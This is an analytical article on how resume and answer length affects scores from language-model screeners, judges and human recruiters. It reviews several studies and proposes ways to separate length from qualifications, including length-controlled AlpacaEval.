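People often cite *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) for an effect of document length. Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding rankers built on Mistral-7B for discrimination. They took 554 real resumes and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and put a name typical of Black or White men or women at the top of each resume. For each job description, they selected the 10% of resumes closest to it and tested whether one group's names appeared significantly more often than another's. With three models and nine occupations, this gave 27 tests for gender and 27 for race.

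They then cut every resume down to a name and a job title and repeated the tests. The table gives the share of tests that significantly favoured each group.

| Names favoured | Full resumes | Name and job title only |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Female | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| White | 85.1% | 62.9% |
| Black | 8.6% | 33.3% |

The share of tests with significant gender differences rose from 63% (17 tests) to 85.2% (23 tests), and the whole increase favoured female names. The share with significant race differences rose only from 93.7% to 96.2%, but the balance shifted towards Black names. Wilson and Caliskan attribute these changes to the name making up a larger share of a short document. The original resumes averaged 1,154 tokens, so the name was a tiny part of the text, whereas it makes up most of "Kenya Williams, Accountant".

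These figures describe gaps between groups at each length. They can't show which length the rankers prefer, because full resumes never competed with cut ones. Suppose a ranker gave a cut resume 0.52 under a woman's name and 0.50 under a man's. If the full resume scored the same under both names, the gender gap would be 0.02 for the cut version and zero for the full one, whether the full resume scored 0.70 or 0.30. Even a direct comparison of the two lengths would not have measured length bias, because the cut resumes contained no qualifications beyond a job title.

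The abstract of Wilson and Caliskan's study mentions an effect of document length on resume selection, which may be why people cite the study as evidence of a length preference. But Wilson and Caliskan list realistic variation in resume length as a subject for future work.

In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used resume length to distinguish two kinds of gender bias. Labour economists call a bias statistical if an employer who knows little about an applicant uses gender to guess at ability. This bias should change as the employer learns more. A taste-based bias is a preference for one gender that more information does not change. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two by varying how much information the resume contains.

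The researchers took 300 resumes from LiveCareer, 100 each from healthcare, finance and construction, and made three versions of each, labelled male, female or neither. Ten language models from 2023 and 2024 scored every version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three versions by score. They also split each resume into passages and kept a random selection amounting to about 10%, 40% or 60% of them. For each model, they then fitted

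rank gap = a + b × ln(number of words)

where the rank gap is the male version's rank minus the female version's, and a can differ from one resume to the next. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive gap favours women. If b is zero, the gap does not depend on length, which would indicate a taste-based bias.

For eight of the ten models, b did not differ significantly from zero. The exceptions were Llama 3 8B, at 0.038, and Claude 3 Sonnet, at −0.066. With Claude 3 Sonnet, cutting a resume to a tenth of its words moved the gap by 0.066 × ln 10, or 0.15 places, in favour of women. The largest possible gap is two places.

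The result for the other eight models depends partly on a very strict significance threshold. Wang and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0005 because they ran about 100 statistical tests. GPT-4o's b was 0.0655, about as far from zero as Claude 3 Sonnet's, but it was among the eight because its p-value was 0.0012. At the usual threshold of 0.05, six of the ten models would have shown a significant change.

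b measures the gap between men's and women's scores. A model could give the full resume a 9 and the shortest version a 4 under every label, and b would still be zero. Every model scored every resume at four lengths, so the researchers could have compared those scores directly, but this would not have isolated the effect of length because the longer versions also contained more facts. The prompt asked the models to rate the "sufficiency of the information", so a fuller resume should have scored higher.

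In *JobFair*, Wang and colleagues also told GPT-4o whether an applicant lived close to the job and whether the applicant had worked in the previous year. The effects of both details changed with resume length. A discrimination audit using 200-word resumes could therefore reach a different conclusion from one with 1,400-word resumes.

### An added section on languages and hobbies

The closest thing to a direct comparison between a resume and a longer version of it comes from a study of ethnic and gender bias in Singapore. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) collected 100 job descriptions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one resume for each. They then made 40 longer versions of each resume by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The details in that section suggested that the candidate belonged to one of eight groups, such as Chinese men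 or Malay women. Eighteen models compared each longer version with the original, in both orders, and could choose a tie. The models also scored every version on its own from 1 to 100.

Some groups had slightly longer sections than others, so Tan and colleagues checked whether length could explain the differences between groups. For each model, they correlated the number of characters in a resume with its win rate and its score. The correlation with win rate averaged −0.020 and ranged from −0.198 for GPT-5.2 to +0.118 for Gemini 3 Pro. The correlation with score averaged −0.109 and was negative for all 18 models. The researchers concluded that length was unlikely to explain why the models ranked some groups above others.

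That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlations are a poor test of length bias because the versions of a resume hardly differed in length. One set of details for a Chinese man includes a robotics club, volunteer repair work and an interest in mechanical keyboards, and takes up about 136 characters. One for a Malay man includes the martial art silat, crowd control at a mosque and gym workouts, and takes up about 91 characters. The difference is about half a line in a resume of perhaps 300 words. A screener that strongly preferred two-page resumes to one-page resumes might still not respond to a difference that small.

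The negative correlations with score are not 18 independent confirmations, because all 18 models scored the same resumes. At a correlation of −0.109, length also accounts for only about 1% of the variation in scores. If the researchers pooled all 100 jobs, most of the variation in length would be between resumes for different jobs. A nurse's resume might be longer than a waiter's and also fit its job description less well, for reasons unrelated to length.

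The win rates against the original resumes are more informative. Averaged over the 18 models, the longer version's win rate was above 50% for all four ethnicities in every type of occupation. It ranged from 55.6% for Indian applicants in mostly male occupations to 64.8% for Chinese applicants in gender-balanced ones. This doesn't conflict with the near-zero correlations, because those compare the longer versions with one another, while the win rates compare each longer version with a resume that lacks the section.

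Whether the models showed length bias depends on whether the added section was relevant. Tan and colleagues excluded jobs that required a particular language and assumed that the new details were irrelevant to the remaining jobs. If so, the section was padding and the models rewarded it. But a second language can be useful in a job whose advertisement doesn't ask for one, and the captain of a basketball team has some experience leading people. The researchers accept that membership of a robotics club may suggest problem-solving ability.

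A follow-up test suggests that content mattered, not length. Tan and colleagues added only a line listing the applicant's languages and repeated the comparison with four models. When the line listed the languages typical of Chinese Singaporeans, usually English and Mandarin, the longer resume won 89% of the time with GPT-5 mini, 55.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 54.5% with Qwen3-8B and about 51% with Mistral Small. With GPT-5 mini, the longer resume won about 76% of the time even with the least successful set of languages. A few extra words can hardly have won by making the resume longer, so GPT-5 mini must have responded to the information or the presence of the line. The same could be true of the full section. To separate the effects of length and content, the researchers could have added a section of equal length that only repeated facts from the rest of the resume.

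Small additions also mattered when the models scored resumes one at a time. On average, a given group had a version with the top score in only about 30% of jobs. If the added details had made no difference, all 41 versions of a resume would have tied for the top score. An employer who interviewed only the top scorers would have excluded many applicants over a few words about hobbies or languages.

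### Padding for both candidates

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, added redundant text to resumes while keeping the facts the same. They chose 17 occupations from O\*NET, a database of occupations and the skills they require. For each one, they invented two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates.

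Each of the 102 candidates had a bullet-point resume and four rewrites of it. One rewrite added redundant summary language around the same facts. Another turned the bullet points into paragraphs, a third polished the prose as an AI writing tool would, and the last imitated the errors software makes when extracting text from a file. A program then checked that each resume contained the required facts and no new relevant skills. Of the 510 resumes, 505 passed.

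The models scored each resume separately, and the researchers compared the scores of every pair of candidates for the same occupation. They counted a flip whenever rewriting both resumes changed the outcome of the comparison. Across the main tests of language models, the flip rate ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%. Llama 3.1 8B identified the stronger candidate most often, in 78.1% of comparisons, but 29.6% of its decisions flipped.

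Chen and Xiao break the flips down by type of rewrite for one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Redundant text had the smallest effect, flipping 63 of 250 decisions (25.2%), compared with 38.0% for paragraphs, 40.4% for polished prose and 47.2% for extraction errors. Chen and Xiao call the breakdown illustrative, and the order may not hold for other models. Qwen identified the stronger candidate only 55.5% of the time, which is not clearly better than simple keyword formulas.

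The 25.2% figure measures instability, not a preference for length, because both candidates in a comparison got the same kind of rewrite. Suppose Ana's original resume scores 70 and Ben's scores 68. If the screener gives every padded resume five extra points, the scores become 75 and 73, and Ana still leads despite a large length bias. If padding instead changes scores at random, Ana might get 68 and Ben 70. That counts as a flip, although the screener has no bias towards either length. The researchers' formula also counts a tie that becomes a one-point lead as a flip, so some of the flips are not reversals.

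A keyword ranker can have a low flip rate and still be biased by length. BM25, whose formula discounts long documents, flipped only 4% of decisions. When both resumes grow, the discount lowers both scores and usually leaves the order unchanged. An applicant who padded a resume while competitors kept theirs short could still lose places. Chen and Xiao also note that their rewrites kept many of the exact phrases that keyword formulas match, which made these rankers look more stable than they might be in practice.

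The missing test could be run on the same scores by averaging the difference between each candidate's padded resume and the original. Both versions would contain the same facts, but the results would apply only to small open models, since the largest in the study had about eight billion parameters. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, other researchers tried to isolate resume length but failed, for reasons the next section explains.

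### Word count in cover letters

Evidence that evaluators reward longer applications comes from cover letters. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an applicant's choice of writing tool affects the result. Eleven language models wrote letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the 5,500 letters from 1 to 10, with and without the candidate's CV.

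To explain why some writers did better, Pagan and colleagues fitted a regression for each evaluator that predicted a letter's score from 19 features of the text, including its word count. When the evaluators saw only the letter, all nine gave higher scores to longer letters, other features being equal. Pagan and colleagues plot the average coefficients but give figures only for the largest. The highest was about 0.83, for similarity to the job advertisement, and the next was about 0.30, for readability. The average for word count can therefore be no higher than about 0.30.

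Each coefficient is the change in predicted score when a feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. For word count, a standard deviation was probably about 40 words, because DeepSeek-R1-8B's letters averaged 288 words, 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and most other writers averaged between 340 and 370. So about 40 extra words corresponded to a difference of at most 0.3 points in predicted score on the ten-point scale.

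This correlation between length and score has some confounds removed, but the 19 features do not include the number of qualifications a letter mentions. A longer letter may therefore have scored better because it included more information about the candidate. Length also depended largely on which model wrote the letter, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the model's other traits. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the longest letters, averaging 370 words, and evaluators scored them 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate. DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote the shortest, which scored 0.26 points below average. But GPT-4o mini's letters were fairly short and still scored 0.44 points above average, probably because they closely echoed the job advertisement.

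The coefficient does not predict what would happen if an applicant added 40 words, either. More words usually mean more sentences and commas, which have their own coefficients, and the type of regression the researchers used tends to divide an effect among related features. All nine evaluators also penalised having more paragraphs, so an applicant who put the extra words into a new paragraph might gain less than the word-count coefficient suggests, or even lose points.

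Comparing the experiment's letters by their target length would be a better test than the regression. The prompt for each letter set a target drawn at random between 350 and 400 words, so a difference in scores between high and low targets would not depend on the candidate or the writer. It could still reflect content, since a writer with more room can mention more of the CV.

The result may matter less in ordinary screening, where the evaluator also reads the CV. With the CV available, the evaluators still rewarded length, but the largest average advantage for any writer fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. Resumes also vary more in length than these letters did. The writers' averages ranged only from 288 to 370 words, while an applicant deciding whether to write a second page may be choosing between 400 words and 800.

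### How human recruiters respond to a second page

A widely reported test of one-page and two-page resumes used human recruiters. ResumeGo's *Settling the Debate* describes a hiring simulation that the company ran in October and November 2018 with 482 recruiters, hiring managers, human resources professionals and executives. According to Pulse Nigeria, participants screened almost 20,000 resumes for a range of jobs and approved 5,375 with two pages and 2,337 with one. Half of the resumes were one page long and half were two, so participants approved about 54% of the two-page resumes and 23% of the one-page ones, a ratio of 2.3 to 1.

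According to ERE, a news site for recruiters, the two-page resumes had 700 to 850 words and the one-page resumes had 350 to 500. The longer resumes could therefore include far more facts, and the reported design did not hold the facts constant. ResumeGo's co-founder, Peter Yang, told HuffPost that participants were impressed by the "sheer amount of information" on two pages. The preference for two pages also grew with seniority, from a ratio of 1.4 for entry-level jobs to 2.6 for mid-level jobs and 2.9 for managerial ones. This would make sense if recruiters valued the content, because senior candidates have more relevant experience to describe.

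Participants also rated how well each resume summarised the candidate's experience and credentials. Two-page resumes averaged 8.6 out of 10 and one-page resumes 7.1. The difference adds little to the approval figures, since a resume with more facts should score higher for how well it covers the candidate's record.

Participants spent an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds on a one-page resume and 4 minutes 5 seconds on a two-page one. Using the midpoint of each word-count range, that is about 177 and 190 words a minute, so they seem to have read the second page about as carefully as the first. But they were reading on paper for a study, and a recruiter with 300 applications on a screen may not reach the second page.

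ResumeGo sells resume writing, and a finding that longer resumes do better gives applicants a reason to buy more of it. The numbers may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to want an independent test in which the long and short resumes give the same facts about the same candidate.

Recruiters' stated preferences are much more evenly divided. ERE cites a survey by the staffing firm Accountemps from the year before the simulation, in which 47% of managers considered two pages ideal for a staff-level job and 46% preferred one. Twenty years earlier, managers had preferred one page by three to one. The 2024 Criteria survey also found recruiters split between one page and two, and only 4% wanted more than two, according to Fortune. In ResumeGo's simulation, by contrast, 70% of the approved resumes had two pages. One plausible reason is that survey respondents were considering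 length in the abstract, while participants in the simulation were reading resumes that also differed in content. A technology recruiter quoted by ERE had seen companies reject applicants because their resumes lacked detail.

ERE also dismissed the issue for automated screening, saying that "Bots don't discriminate on size". The length discount in BM25 is a counterexample. A screener trained on recruiters' choices like those in the simulation could also learn to reward length as a shortcut, as reward models do. It might then favour a padded two-page resume that the recruiters would have rejected.

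## Separating length from qualifications by experimental design

A test of length bias needs pairs of resumes that state the same qualifications at different lengths. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of having a language model write such pairs, but had to drop all three before testing any screener.

The researchers were looking for factors that influence a language model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. To study hiring decisions, they used 1,336 pairs of resumes and job descriptions. One language model proposed factors that might matter, such as gender, fluency in Spanish or resume length. Another wrote two versions of each resume, one that strengthened the factor and one that weakened it. The researchers then checked whether screeners offered interviews more often for one version than the other.

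Such a comparison is informative only if the two versions don't differ in other ways that matter. GPT-5.2 therefore rated up to 100 pairs for each factor, from 1 (not a valid comparison) to 5 (only the factor changes), and the researchers kept a factor if at least 75% of its pairs got a 4 or a 5. Only 35% of the hiring factors passed, compared with 80% for loan applications and 73% for university admissions. The three attempts to vary length or wordiness all fell well short:

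| Longer version | Shorter version | Pairs rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three more bullet points for each job | One sentence for each job | 10% |
| A detailed summary of teaching philosophy | Whole sections of experience removed | 28% |
| Each bullet point expanded to two long sentences | Each bullet point cut to five words | 48% |

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers went through 40 resumes from the first two attempts line by line. In the longer versions, the rewriting model had added 133 lines about duties, 58 achievements with figures, 22 lines about skills and four certifications. For example, it added that one applicant had cut downtime by 30%. In the shorter versions, the model had removed 104 lines about duties, 18 achievements, 17 lines about skills and three entire jobs. A screener that preferred the longer version would often have been choosing the better candidate.

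The changes in length were also uneven. The longer versions averaged only 4.9% longer than the originals, while the shorter ones averaged 34.9% shorter. Almost nine-tenths of the difference in length came from cutting, so the comparison would mostly have tested how screeners treat a resume with its details removed. The third attempt had the same problem, with versions 13.0% longer and 48.4% shorter. A bullet point about using children's literature to teach reading, writing and grammar became "Used children's literature", which leaves out what the applicant taught.

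Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that their rewriting model could not change length without changing substance. Their instructions were probably much of the reason. A model told to add three bullet points to every job has to add content, and few bullet points can be cut to five words without losing information. When Chen and Xiao started from a fixed list of facts and checked each version against it, nearly all their rewrites passed. GPT-5.2 may also have been a little strict in its ratings. One of the researchers independently rated 75 pairs and was usually more lenient than GPT-5.2 where they disagreed. That could matter for the third attempt but would hardly affect the first.

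### Changes that come with rewriting

A rewrite that keeps every fact can still change the tone, grammar or formatting. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when told to change only one feature of a text. One test changed whether a film review began with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. A review full of typos scored −7.6, but scored −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, which made the reward model appear to penalize opening vowels.

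The researchers' solution was to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original feature, and to compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite began with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. Neither rewrite contained typos, so the difference between them was zero, as it should be. For an answer that was originally long, the effect of length would be

score(shortened, then lengthened again) − score(shortened)

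On several reward models, this method gave much smaller effects of length than a comparison of naturally long and short answers did.

Double rewriting does not solve the problem with resumes, however. The proof that it works assumes that unwanted changes are equally likely whether the model is lengthening or shortening the text. Typo correction fits this assumption because GPT-4o corrects typos in both cases. Changes to achievements don't fit, because the model invents achievements when it lengthens a resume and deletes real ones when it shortens one. The method can remove an effect of style, but researchers still have to keep the facts the same across versions of a resume.

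### A collection of CVs that length could sort

Length can also distort a test when the candidates are invented from scratch. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, audited a tool that suggests the order in which academic hiring committees should read CVs. The tool ranks the CVs with an embedding model, then learns from committee members, who label some of them as relevant or irrelevant. The researchers tested it on 300 CVs that a language model wrote for a real computer science vacancy, with 75 in each of four tiers from unsuitable to excellent.

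The model wrote longer CVs for better candidates without being told to. The average CV had 3,945 characters in the bottom tier and 6,292 in the top tier. The shortest top-tier CV had 5,263 characters and the longest CV in any other tier had 5,243, so the top tier could be identified perfectly by length alone.

The researchers measured rankings with normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. In its common form, each document has a grade for relevance, and the ranking earns the sum of

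grade ÷ log₂(position + 1)

A document in first place counts in full, one in third place counts half, and later ones count less. The score is the sum of these counts divided by the highest possible sum, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The trained tool scored 0.9997, and sorting the CVs by number of characters scored 0.994. Before it had any labels, the embedding model scored 0.918, which is worse than sorting by character count.

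The difference between the trained tool and the character count was clearer on another measure. A committee that read the longest CVs first would have had to read 64% of the pile to find 95% of the relevant candidates. With the tool, it would have had to read 49%, close to the minimum of 47.5%. Ranking by length put the best candidates first but did badly further down, where some relevant candidates had short CVs.

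Mohammadi and colleagues made a second collection of CVs for the same vacancy and tiers, but asked for 700 to 800 words in each. The rank correlation between length and tier fell from 0.862 to 0.395. The trained tool still did well, needing 48.2% of the pile after 24 labels. Without labels, the correlation between the embedding model's scores and the tiers fell from 0.634 to 0.510, so part of its earlier success probably came from length. They had also switched to a different model to write the CVs, which may explain some of the change.

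The new collection also had a shortcut, which was to count how often a CV mentioned the conferences and journals named in the job advertisement. This count had a rank correlation of 0.934 with the tiers, up from 0.766. The researchers wrote, "Controlling one proxy promotes the next". The tiers were partly defined by publications in those places, and the mentions stood out more with length held nearly constant.

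This shortcut is less clearly a fault than the first one, because the employer asked for such publications. But a tool that counts conference names could do as well on this collection as one that recognises a strong publication record, and it would also reward an applicant who had only attended the conferences. Anyone who builds a set of test resumes can easily look for such shortcuts by sorting the resumes by word count, number of lines and keyword matches before using them.

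### What equal length can and cannot do

Other researchers hold length roughly constant so that it doesn't skew a test of something else. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose the better-qualified of two applicants. They had language models write a resume that met a job's basic requirements, and then add one to three preferred qualifications or remove one to three basic ones. They instructed the models to keep each new version within 10% of the original length. Without that limit, the better resume would usually have been longer, and a screener that always chose the longer resume would have scored well.

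When the resumes differed by only one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 87% or 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the resumes. When they differed by three, it did so in 99%. Llama 3.3 70B, which often declared a tie, chose the better resume in only 44% or 50% of pairs that differed by one qualification. The length limit makes it much more plausible that these figures reflect how well the models recognise qualifications.

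When the length is fixed, however, adding a fact to a resume usually means removing something, and the tester has to check what was removed. In one of the researchers' examples, the resume meant to be stronger gained a line about introducing AI and automation with translation vendors. That line replaced one about managing those vendors' service agreements and budgets, so the resume lost evidence of another qualification and was not better in every respect.

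Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, controlled for length when studying whether models prefer their own writing. They took 2,245 human-written resumes, removed the opening summaries and had language models write new ones from the rest of each resume. The evaluator then chose between two summaries of the same candidate. To prevent a preference for long text from affecting the choice, the researchers told the models to write between 32 and 84 words, the first and third quartiles of the human summaries' lengths.

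This gives the generated summaries a typical length but does not match each one's length to that of the human summary it is compared with. By definition, about half of the human summaries lie outside that range, and the longest had 1,216 words. An evaluator could still be comparing a ten-word human summary with an 80-word generated one, so the researchers also included word count in their statistical analysis. After these adjustments, GPT-4o's self-preference was 82 percentage points, equivalent to choosing its own summaries about 91% of the time.

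Using equal lengths keeps length bias from affecting these studies' results, but it also prevents them from measuring that bias. If a screener adds two points for every 100 words, two 400-word resumes each gain eight points, and the bonus doesn't affect which one wins. The screener could score real applications, which vary in length, by the same rule, and a test with equal lengths would never detect it.

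### Crossing qualifications with length

A tester can measure the effects of both qualifications and length by varying them independently. For each pair of candidates, one weaker and one stronger, the tester writes a concise and a padded version of each candidate's resume, making four resumes in total.

The tester starts with a list of facts rather than a finished resume. To strengthen a candidate without lengthening the resume, the tester can make the facts more impressive while keeping the same number of them. For example, the weaker candidate managed a payroll team of two and cut errors by a tenth, while the stronger one managed a team of six and cut errors by a third. Both versions take the same number of words, so the tester doesn't have to remove or shorten any other fact.

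The padded versions then restate these facts in more words. A program can check that every employer, date, figure and skill on the list appears in both versions and that neither contains any others. People should also read a sample, because a program can miss an implied qualification. Castleman and colleagues read 80 of their generated pairs and removed four with minor errors.

Each rewrite should also keep the facts in the same sections. In that study, models chose the better candidate in about 83% of pairs when the added or removed qualification appeared in the body of the resume, but in only about two-thirds when it appeared only in the opening summary. The second figure comes from 28 cases, but a rewrite that moves a certificate from the education section into the summary could still change the score for reasons unrelated to length.

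The same writer should produce both the concise and the padded version of a resume. The results of Xu and colleagues suggest that if a person writes the concise version and GPT-4o pads it, a screener built on GPT-4o might score the padded version higher because it is in GPT-4o's style. A simple precaution is to have one model write both versions from the list of facts, then repeat the test with a second model as the writer.

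That model should not see the job advertisement while it writes the padding, because it may copy keywords that a keyword ranker would reward. The tester can study this effect by comparing a padded version that repeats terms from the advertisement with one that avoids them.

The following scores are invented to show how three screeners might rate the four resumes from 0 to 100. The concise versions are 400 words long and the padded ones are 800.

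| Screener | Weaker, concise | Weaker, padded | Stronger, concise | Stronger, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards length | 60 | 68 | 60 | 68 |
| Rewards content | 60 | 60 | 72 | 72 |
| Rewards both | 60 | 68 | 72 | 80 |

The effect of padding is the padded score minus the concise score for the same candidate, averaged over the two candidates. It is eight points for the first screener, zero for the second and eight for the third. The effect of qualifications is the stronger candidate's score minus the weaker one's at the same length. It is zero for the first screener and 12 points for each of the other two.

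Simpler tests would miss differences between these screeners. In a collection like the first set of academic CVs, where stronger candidates always have longer documents, the tester would see only the second and fifth columns. All three screeners would put the stronger candidate first, including the one that ignores qualifications. If every resume had 400 words, the second and third screeners would give identical scores. If both candidates padded their resumes, as in Chen and Xiao's comparisons, neither the second nor the third screener would change its ranking.

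The hardest test compares the stronger candidate's concise resume with the weaker candidate's padded one. The third screener still scores the stronger candidate higher, 72 to 68, but padding has cut the lead from 12 points to four. A candidate only slightly better than the weaker one, with a concise resume that scored 66, would lose to the padded resume. With this screener, padding adds eight points, two-thirds as many as managing six people instead of two. An employer may find that comparison easier to judge than a correlation coefficient.

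The tester should also report the effect for each candidate separately. Suppose padding raised the weaker candidate's score from 60 to 68 but lowered the stronger one's from 72 to 70. The average effect would be only three points, although padding had cut the stronger candidate's lead from 12 points to two. That could happen if longer text made both the gaps in a weak record and the achievements in a strong one harder to notice.

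Two lengths are too few to describe a bias that changes direction. If a screener gave the same candidate 60 points at 400 words, 66 at 600, 68 at 800 and 61 at 1,200, a test with only the shortest and longest versions would find a difference of just one point. Testing four or five amounts of padding would reveal the peak. Each longer version should contain the whole of the one before it, so that each step only adds text. Recording which versions exceed the screener's input limit also helps.

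The effect of qualifications also shows whether the screener can tell resumes apart at all, much as Soumik's truncated answers did for judges.

For pairwise screeners, the tester can compare the same versions two at a time, in both orders, and allow ties. Two versions of the same candidate should tie, but some models will choose a winner. When Castleman and colleagues showed models two equally qualified software engineers with different demographic details, Gemini 2.5 Pro declared a tie in 99% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. A model that rarely declares ties will choose many winners even if it has no length bias, so the tester can check for bias by comparing how often the model chooses each length.

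Tests with invented candidates may overstate how well models perform. With real resumes from a Reddit forum, the models in that study chose the better candidate nine percentage points less often on average. A tester could therefore repeat the experiment with a few dozen real resumes, padding them by hand and asking the applicants to confirm that no facts had changed.

### Why each resume needs several scores

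A screener may score the same resume differently each time. In July 2026, the privacy campaign group Privacy International reported its trials of two recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, in *Humanless Resources?*. According to the group's *Technical Annex* (2026), staff created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and applied to each listing once with the same CV. They also submitted the same CV ten times to a single listing.

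On Talenteria, the legal officer's CV scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's CV from 1.9 to 3.3. Scores also varied when staff applied repeatedly to one listing. Manatal was more consistent with the technologist's own CV, rating it a 28% match in eight of ten applications, but it rated a ChatGPT-written CV for the same job at 55% in one application and 78% in another.

These differences can decide an application. Talenteria lets employers automatically reject candidates who score below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 6, two of the ten identical legal officers would have failed. When the staff set that threshold in a second round, the software did not apply it reliably. Several technologists scored 2.83, but it rejected only two.

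Talenteria (2026) replied to Privacy International that AI evaluation "may involve some variability" and that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. It also said it had since moved to newer models and changed its scoring, so the current product may behave differently. Manatal did not respond.

Variation on this scale could easily look like length bias. The range of ten values from a bell curve is on average about three times their standard deviation, so the legal officer's scores suggest a standard deviation of roughly 0.56 points. If a tester scored one concise and one padded resume once each, the difference between them would have a 95% margin of error of about

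1.96 × 0.56 × √2 ≈ 1.6 points

A padded resume could score a point and a half higher than the unpadded version by chance. Averaging ten scores for each version would shrink that difference to about half a point.

The test also needs many candidates, not just repeated scores of the same two resumes, because padding may help some candidates more than others. Suppose the true effect of padding differs between candidates with a standard deviation of half a point, and the tester can collect 100 scores. Scoring one candidate's two versions 50 times each would estimate the average effect across candidates with a standard error of about 0.51 points. Scoring both versions once for each of 50 candidates would reduce the standard error to about 0.13. A sensible plan is to use many candidates and score each version two or three times, because the repeated scores also show how much of the variation is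 random.

The tester should alternate between concise and padded versions, because a change of model halfway through, like the one Talenteria made after the trials, could otherwise look like an effect of padding. Separate but identical listings are also useful, because a platform might recognise a second application from the same person.

Because some decisions change at random, the net change in interviews is more useful than the share of decisions that flip. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 candidates apply twice with unchanged resumes, and 16 decisions change, eight in each direction. When the same candidates switch to padded resumes, 30 decisions change, 24 from rejection to interview and six from interview to rejection. The flip rate rises from 8% to 15%, and padding produces a net gain of 18 interviews.

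### When padding is evidence of poor writing

An employer might argue that a screener should score the padded version of a resume lower, because an applicant who pads a resume may also pad reports.

For each job, Castleman and colleagues divide a candidate's attributes into relevant and irrelevant ones. A valid screener must respond to the relevant attributes (criterion validity) and ignore the irrelevant ones (discriminant validity). Concise writing is relevant for an editor and probably irrelevant for a warehouse worker. The employer should decide whether concision is relevant before seeing the results, since almost any penalty can be justified afterwards.

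If padding is evidence of poor writing, that can justify only a lower score for the padded version. A screener that scores it higher is making a worse mistake than one that ignores the padding. A penalty must also be proportionate. If a screener subtracted eight points for padding and added 12 for managing a team of six instead of two, the penalty would be justified only if the employer believed that concision matters two-thirds as much as that experience.

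The test can also separate the effect of writing quality from that of length. The tester could hire an editor to write a long version that is clear and pleasant to read but adds no facts, and have people rate the writing without seeing the screener's scores. If the screener penalises this version as much as a clumsy one of the same length, it is probably responding to length. Asking for separate scores for qualifications and writing may also help, since padding should then lower only the writing score.

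Another check is to compare the penalty for padding across jobs. A screener that weighs writing skill by its relevance to the job should penalise padding more for an editor than for a warehouse worker. If it subtracts eight points from both, the employer cannot easily defend the warehouse worker's penalty as a judgement about skills the job requires. Even for the editor, padding may not reflect the applicant's writing skill, because a chatbot may have written it.

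## Adjusting scores for length statistically

Statistical adjustment uses existing scores to estimate what they would have been if the documents had been equally long. It can help when testers cannot submit specially written documents. An employer may have only last year's applications and their scores, and a benchmark may contain thousands of answers that would be expensive to rewrite. The main methods were developed to compare chat models, and their assumptions are harder to defend for resumes.

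### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 requests. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer every request, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The benchmark's developers did not correct for length at first, because people seemed to share the judge's biases. Once AlpacaEval had a public leaderboard, it became clear that making a model wordier could raise its rank.

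The standard correction comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference:

probability of winning = sigmoid(model term + length term + request term)

The model term is the general gap in quality between the tested model and the baseline. The request term allows for some requests being harder for the baseline than others, and for models differing in how much that matters. The length term is

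φ × tanh((length of tested answer − length of baseline answer) ÷ s)

where s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ is the strength of the length effect for that model. The tanh function flattens out, so a lead of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a lead of three as 0.995. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and average the remaining prediction over all the requests.

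Suppose, with invented numbers, a model has a model term of −0.4 and a φ of 1, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we leave out the request term, the model's chance of winning is sigmoid(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. At equal length, it is sigmoid(−0.4), or 40%. This adjusted figure still behaves like a win rate, since a model compared with itself gets 50% and swapping the two models turns 40% into 60%.

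Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to answer either as concisely as possible or with as much detail as possible. The table gives win rates in percent for verbose, standard and concise prompts, in that order.

| Model | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 / 50.0 / 22.9 | 51.6 / 50.0 / 41.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 / 18.3 / 13.7 | 23.2 / 23.7 / 23.0 |
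| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 / 15.7 / 9.2 | 30.3 / 25.3 / 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.8 / 9.2 / 7.4 | 22.0 / 19.3 / 15.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo's answers are compared with its own standard answers here, so one sentence in the prompt was enough to move its original score by 41 points. The correction cut that range to about 10 points. Claude 2.1's range shrank less, from 15.2 points to 12.1. GPT-3.5 Turbo's range grew slightly in points but shrank relative to the model's average score, which roughly doubled. A perfect correction would not necessarily make the three scores equal, because a concise answer may leave out something useful and should then lose.

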